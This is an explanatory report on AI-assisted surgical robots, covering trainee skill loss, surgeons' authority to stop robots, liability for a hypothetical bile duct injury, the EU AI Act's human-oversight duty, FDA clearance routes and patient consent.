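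Training programs seldom seem to report how much of an operation the trainee performs. *A systematic review of comprehensive Robotic-assisted surgical (RAS) curricula* mentions one case log that recorded which steps trainees performed and the percentage of time they were active at the console. Thirteen publications reported the number of operations, but only six measured skill during them.

Robots with more autonomy could reduce practice further by taking over jobs that trainees often do before they operate, such as holding the camera, suctioning blood and managing thread. A camera robot could deprive a trainee of hours spent learning the anatomy. But a safe automatic boundary might persuade a surgeon to let a trainee operate sooner. Neither effect has been measured, so hospitals that introduce such robots should track trainees' time in control before and afterward.

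### Preserving unassisted skill

Guidance that is gradually withdrawn has the most experimental support, but only for beginners and only within a single session. A convincing trial would compare it with constant guidance and with none, then test everyone without help weeks later. Software could adjust the guidance to each trainee's errors instead of following a fixed schedule, so that someone who learns slowly doesn't lose it too soon.

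Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. For decisions, Vaishya and Vaish suggest that trainees form their own plan before looking at the AI's, then explain any disagreement. Both proposals are sensible and inexpensive, but the Polish study suggests that time without AI may not be enough. After AI was introduced, doctors in that study performed 47% of their examinations without it, and their unassisted detection still fell. If AI caused the drop, unassisted work needs a clear goal and feedback to preserve skill.

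Testing surgeons with guidance switched off can reveal a loss of skill but doesn't prevent it. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery* says the critical test of training is whether performance persists when guidance is removed. Researchers have used such tests in the two simulator experiments and the two colonoscopy studies, so the tests are clearly feasible. No trial has shown that routine testing keeps surgeons skilled.

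Small changes in skill are hard to detect from results in patients. By a standard calculation, a clinic would need about 825 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in its adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Serious surgical errors are much rarer than missed adenomas, so a hospital could not rely on its complication rate to reveal a decline in skill. A simulator can give every surgeon the same difficult case each year and measure the result directly.

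Surgeons also need practice in recovering from failures, which routine unassisted work seldom provides. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery* proposes simulations in which navigation fails, the software gives a wrong prompt, or the team has to convert to open surgery. There is a precedent in aviation, where, according to Vaishya and Vaish, the US Federal Aviation Administration has repeatedly urged airlines to preserve pilots' manual flying skills. But nobody appears to have tested whether practising with simulated failures preserves surgeons' ability to take over from an AI-assisted robot. Such practice is still worth requiring, because a surgeon whose robot fails during an operation has no time to relearn how to finish it by hand.

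## Who has the last word in the operating room, and who is liable?

A surgeon who could finish the operation by hand still needs the authority to switch the robot off, and at present usually has it. Colleagues can also stop an assisted step, the hospital can decline to offer it, and the manufacturer may have set limits that nobody in the room can change. If the patient is harmed, the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer could all be liable, and courts have decided too few cases to show how they would divide liability.

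### Starting, refusing and stopping

The powers are divided roughly as follows, though details vary between hospitals and countries:

| | Before the operation | During an assisted step |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | can refuse the assistance | is under anesthesia |
| Surgeon | decides whether to use it | starts it, and can override or stop it |
| Bedside assistant | can report a fault | can press the emergency stop |
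| Anesthesiologist | can object that the patient is not fit for it | can call for a pause if the patient's condition worsens |
| Hospital | decides which functions to buy and who may use them | has no direct part |
| Manufacturer | sets limits in the software | has no direct part, but its limits still apply |

Granados, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* that the surgeon or, in some situations, the anesthesiologist is ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. They also warn that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-makers may ignore colleagues' concerns, sometimes with catastrophic results.

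Their own proposal could make this problem worse. They suggest that AI offer the surgeon several options for the next step, each with an estimated chance of success. The surgeon would choose one, change it if necessary and carry it out, and the rest of the team would receive instructions for their roles. Showing the options only to the core decision-makers would make it clear who is in charge. But a bedside assistant couldn't alert the surgeon to a missed warning without seeing it too.

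It would be safer if only the surgeon could start or resume an assisted step, but anyone on the team could halt it. A needless halt usually delays the operation by only a few seconds, as long as closed instrument jaws stay closed. Granados and colleagues want to restrict voice commands to authorized users, which makes sense for every command except "stop".

The manufacturer's limits are harder to fit into this arrangement. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues want developers to build in guardrails that prevent use on patients for whom a tool is unsuitable. For example, a tool trained on patients with Crohn's disease might give inaccurate results for ulcerative colitis, a similar bowel disease, so the software should not run for those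 patients.

A surgeon who runs into such a guardrail before the operation can work without the tool. A limit that stops an instrument on its way to a bleeding vessel is more serious, because the manufacturer has overruled the surgeon without knowing the situation. Before buying a robot, hospitals should ask for a list of all such limits and find out which ones the surgeon can override.

### The case for keeping surgeons in charge

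Granados and colleagues conclude that surgeons must remain the primary decision-makers, although they expect AI to become better than surgeons at predicting outcomes during an operation. They give three reasons why AI is unlikely to decide alone. It will struggle with emergencies, unusual patients and operations nobody has performed before. Surgeons usually understand the context of the operation best. And as long as people have a role in the operating room, it will be unclear whether an error was the fault of a person, the algorithm or the manufacturer.

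The first two reasons concern competence, so they may weaken as software improves. The third, clearer liability, is a weak argument for the patient's safety. Putting the surgeon in charge clarifies liability mainly by placing more of it on the surgeon, which doesn't make an error less likely.

Granados and colleagues also cite research that counts against their proposal. On average, people working with AI performed significantly worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and the results were worst for decision-making tasks. A surgeon who picks from a list of AI suggestions might therefore choose worse than the software would. This research was not specific to surgery, and Granados and colleagues call for surgical experiments. Until software can handle emergencies by itself, though, someone in the room has to be able to take charge.

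*Frontiers in Science* summarizes commentaries on the article. Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of the American hospital group Northwell Health think AI could standardize surgery and improve outcomes, but they want safeguards so that surgeons can still innovate and develop the judgment to oversee autonomous systems. Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University emphasizes shared situation awareness, clear communication of the surgeon's intentions, and models of the individual patient that keep the robot within protective boundaries. These boundaries would settle some decisions in advance, so the surgeon would remain in charge only if the surgeon had checked and approved them.

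The SAGES white paper also calls the operating surgeon the final decision-maker. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a viewpoint in the *Bulletin* of the American College of Surgeons, Jacobs (2026) argues for common standards and clear accountability, as in aviation. He was not speaking for the College.

Surgeons have less influence over a product before it reaches the operating room. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) quotes a *JAMA* article saying that many surgical societies have no permanent liaison with regulators, while technology companies and hospital managers are always represented. Surgeons may therefore have the last word during an operation but little say over the limits and warnings they work with.

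### How SAGES divides the risk

Hashimoto and colleagues trace the risks of surgical AI to the system itself, the person using it and the institution that introduces it. Their account of liability follows the same division:

| Party | Possible grounds for liability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | defective design, inadequate testing or failure to warn | does not tell users that the software is untested on inflamed gallbladders |
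| Hospital | poor selection, maintenance or monitoring of the product | keeps using an overlay after its accuracy has dropped |
| Surgeon | care below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon | follows an overlay that is plainly wrong |

More than one party can be at fault. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes and harm occurs when the holes line up. In their example, two failures by the developer, two by the hospital and one by the surgeon together lead to a bile duct injury.

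Contracts can change who ends up paying. A developer may include a disclaimer of liability, or a clause that makes the hospital cover its losses if a patient sues. A hospital that signs such a contract takes on the risk of faults in software it did not write and may not be able to inspect.

To reduce these risks, Hashimoto and colleagues recommend that each hospital set up a committee to review AI products, audit their performance regularly and withdraw those that get worse. They compare monitoring at the point of care to the work of hospital pharmacists, who check that doctors use drugs correctly. They suggest that small hospitals, which may lack the money and expertise for this, work with specialist societies and insurers.

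### Blame for an error that nobody could catch

A surgeon who has the final say over a robot may be blamed for an error that nobody could have stopped, such as the robot's needle hitting a vessel within 0.6 seconds. The principle of meaningful human control is supposed to prevent this kind of misplaced blame.

In principle, the legal definition of negligence answers this objection. Negligence means falling short of what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in similar circumstances, so a surgeon who failed to react in 0.6 seconds was not negligent if no competent surgeon could have reacted that fast.

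Surgeons have some reason to worry about liability. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have been reluctant to excuse doctors who blamed a tool. Courts have held doctors liable for relying on wrong guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information independently. A doctor usually has time to check a guideline, so these cases are a poor guide to liability for a fast-moving robot's errors. But a court may watch the recording slowly and repeatedly, which may make the error look much easier to catch than it was.

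Because the surgeon chooses to start the automated step, the surgeon is responsible for selecting a suitable patient and knowing the robot's limits. However, the surgeon can only take account of weaknesses that the developer has disclosed.

A third reply is that the patient can sue the developer or the hospital instead. This helps the surgeon only if someone can show that the product was defective or the hospital was careless, and a defect is harder to prove when the software's reasoning is opaque. Congdon gives the recent recall of the TruDi navigation system as an example of unresolved liability.

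The objection is strongest when a manufacturer relies on the surgeon to catch the robot's errors without having tested whether surgeons can. If typical surgeons can't stop an error in a simulator, it would be reasonable to treat that error as a design fault, even if a surgeon was watching.

### One injured bile duct, three versions

Suppose a surgeon is removing a gallbladder, and an overlay wrongly marks part of the common bile duct in green as safe to cut. The surgeon cuts there, and the patient needs another operation to repair the duct.

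If the duct was plainly visible, the surgeon was probably negligent, since a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognized the mistake. If scar tissue hid it, the surgeon may still be at fault, because a prudent surgeon would not rely on a green marking instead of a clear view. The surgeon's best defense would be that the anatomy itself was misleading and the overlay matched how it looked. Such illusions are a known problem even without AI. A 2003 report by Way and colleagues, cited by Hashimoto and colleagues, found that surgeons' visual shortcuts led to bile duct injuries in keyhole surgery.

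The surgeon's lawyer might also cite the experiment in which surgeons accepted most of the wrong overlays they saw, to show that the mistake is common. But a surgeon can still be negligent in making a common mistake.

The developer could also be liable, whatever the surgeon did. The patient's lawyer would investigate whether the company had tested the software on similar gallbladders and warned users about its weaknesses. The hospital's liability would depend partly on whether it had trained the surgeon and installed the latest update.

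If the overlay had correctly marked the duct in red and the surgeon had cut it anyway, convinced it was a different structure, the developer would have a much stronger defense because the product worked. The surgeon would have a weaker one, because checking again would have taken little time. Hashimoto and colleagues use almost the same example to illustrate confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes.

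That assessment could change if 20 of the last 25 red markings had been false alarms, because the surgeon would have good reason to distrust the next one. The developer and the hospital would have to explain why they had left such an unreliable warning in use. The surgeon might still be negligent for not looking again before making an irreversible cut.

Refusing an AI's advice doesn't necessarily protect a doctor from blame either. The white paper cites a survey in which members of the public judged cases where AI had recommended departing from standard care. Clinicians who rejected the advice were no safer from blame if the patient did badly. But the survey measured public opinion, not court decisions. It also concerned advice to do something unusual, whereas the red marking was a warning to be careful.

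In the third version, the robot cuts the duct while the surgeon supervises. This case is hypothetical, because no cleared robot does this step by itself. If the robot displayed the planned cut and waited until the surgeon approved it, the surgeon's position is much the same as with the wrong green overlay, because the surgeon had time to compare the plan with the anatomy.

If the robot closed its scissors in half a second without the surgeon's approval, the surgeon had no realistic chance to stop it. The surgeon could be at fault only for starting the step, for instance on a patient with unusual anatomy that the robot was not designed to handle. Otherwise, most of the blame should fall on the developer for designing a robot that cuts without approval, and perhaps on the hospital for buying it.

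A plain video of the operation would show the same cut in all three versions. To tell them apart, an investigator would need a recording of what the surgeon saw, including the overlay, and a log of every command, so hospitals should make sure their systems save both.

### The European duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the "provider", usually the manufacturer, to design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, current wording). The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the "deployer" (here the hospital) to carry out, or do both. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

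The people overseeing the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The words "safe state" matter for surgery because freezing every instrument is not always safe. Nobody can reverse a cut, so the right to refuse beforehand is more valuable for robots that cut. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" might allow a limit that the surgeon can't override, though Article 14 doesn't settle this.

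The AI Act's provision on automation bias covers awareness of the bias, but awareness may not be enough, since physicians trained in how AI fails have still followed wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. Regulators can easily check that a stop button works, but would find it much harder to check some of the other abilities listed in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), such as interpreting outputs correctly.

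Article 14 does not apply yet, but it will cover most surgical robots with AI. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's analysis, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment under EU device law. Most medical devices with AI need this assessment. Industry associations had campaigned for device law alone to cover these products, but the EU's 2026 amendments kept them under both device law and the AI Act.

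The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements for medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells its first robot of a certain model in June 2028 can still sell identical ones in 2030 without meeting Article 14. A new function that lets the robot cut by itself would presumably be a significant change, but it is less clear whether retraining an overlay would be. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, which may affect some public hospitals.

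The requirements could still become lighter. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's duties because device law already gives equal or better protection. Article 14 is among the provisions it may limit. A wider reform of device law is also under discussion. *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, an article on the Romanian news site caleaeuropeana.ro, reports that the European Parliament's health committee wants to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices. The committee, whose position is not law, also wants medical institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices.

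### American review and technical standards

The FDA places most surgical robots in class II, which covers moderate-risk devices. Granados and colleagues suggest that more autonomous robots may have to move to class III, the highest class. Most robots have gone through the 510(k) route, which relies on equivalence to an existing product, while an entirely new kind of device goes through the "de novo" route.

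The 510(k) route allows what critics call "predicate creep", in which changes that each look small add up to a device that does far more than the original. Suppose the FDA has cleared a robot that holds a camera. A second company adds automatic tracking and claims equivalence to the first robot, then a third adds automatic tissue retraction and claims equivalence to the second. Granados and colleagues cite a study of recalled AI devices, which found that most were recent products with poor clinical validation and that many had come through this route.

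Most AI software that the FDA has approved is "locked", meaning its learned settings stay fixed and changing them requires another review. Hashimoto and colleagues describe an exception, the predetermined change control plan, in which the company tells the FDA in advance what it expects to change and how it will retrain and update the software. It can then make those changes without a new application each time. For instance, the maker of a bile duct overlay might plan to retrain it on more inflamed gallbladders. The maker would presumably need a new review to let the software steer the instruments as well.

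Even a planned update can affect liability. A surgeon who has learned where an overlay tends to fail may not know that an update has changed its errors. The hospital should tell surgeons about updates before they next operate, and record which version was used in each operation.

Technical standards have also fallen behind. Granados and colleagues explain that regulators treat most soft-tissue robots as medical electrical equipment rather than true robots, because the machines can't be programmed and don't act autonomously. Manufacturers follow general standards for risk management, quality control and electrical safety. A newer standard, IEC 80601-2-77, covers surgical robots, but Granados and colleagues say more work is needed to keep such standards relevant. The IEC's technical report on autonomy helps engineers describe a robot but sets no requirements for manufacturers.

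### What patients should know

Before an operation, the surgeon has to explain the procedure, its benefits and risks, and the reasonable alternatives. Hashimoto and colleagues say this explanation should cover what the AI does, how it could fail, how the surgeon will check and override it, and what experience the surgeon has with it. The surgeon should also explain how the operation would differ without AI. Jacobs adds that patients must understand who, or what, is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. Accountability is still somewhat uncertain, and the surgeon would have to tell the patient so.

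The explanation can be in plain language. A surgeon could say that software will outline the bile duct on the screen, that the outline is sometimes wrong, and that the surgeon will confirm the anatomy before cutting. If a robot will carry out a step by itself, the surgeon should name the step and explain who will be watching and how they can stop the robot. Ehsan Jazini, a spinal surgeon whom Congdon interviewed, shows his patients examples of what robotic surgery looks like.

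Patients may have mistaken ideas about AI surgery. Some expect it to be free of errors, while others are deeply afraid of it. Even professional publications can mislead them. Jacobs writes that robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention, but does not mention that the best-known experiment used organs from dead pigs and covered only part of the operation. He also says robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4 autonomy, but the FDA review by Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot at that level.

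Use of the patient's data needs separate consent. Granados and colleagues propose that patients be able to accept AI assistance but refuse to let a company train software on their records or videos. They should also be able to change their minds later. The separation is sensible because a patient who needs the operation might otherwise feel forced to give up the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues suggest formal certification for surgeons who use particular AI tools. If a surgeon did not tell a patient that they were uncertified, and the patient was then harmed, the surgeon could be liable for inadequate consent even if the operation met the usual standard. Patients could ask whether their surgeon was certified, but certification would protect them only if the training included recognizing and stopping the tool's errors.
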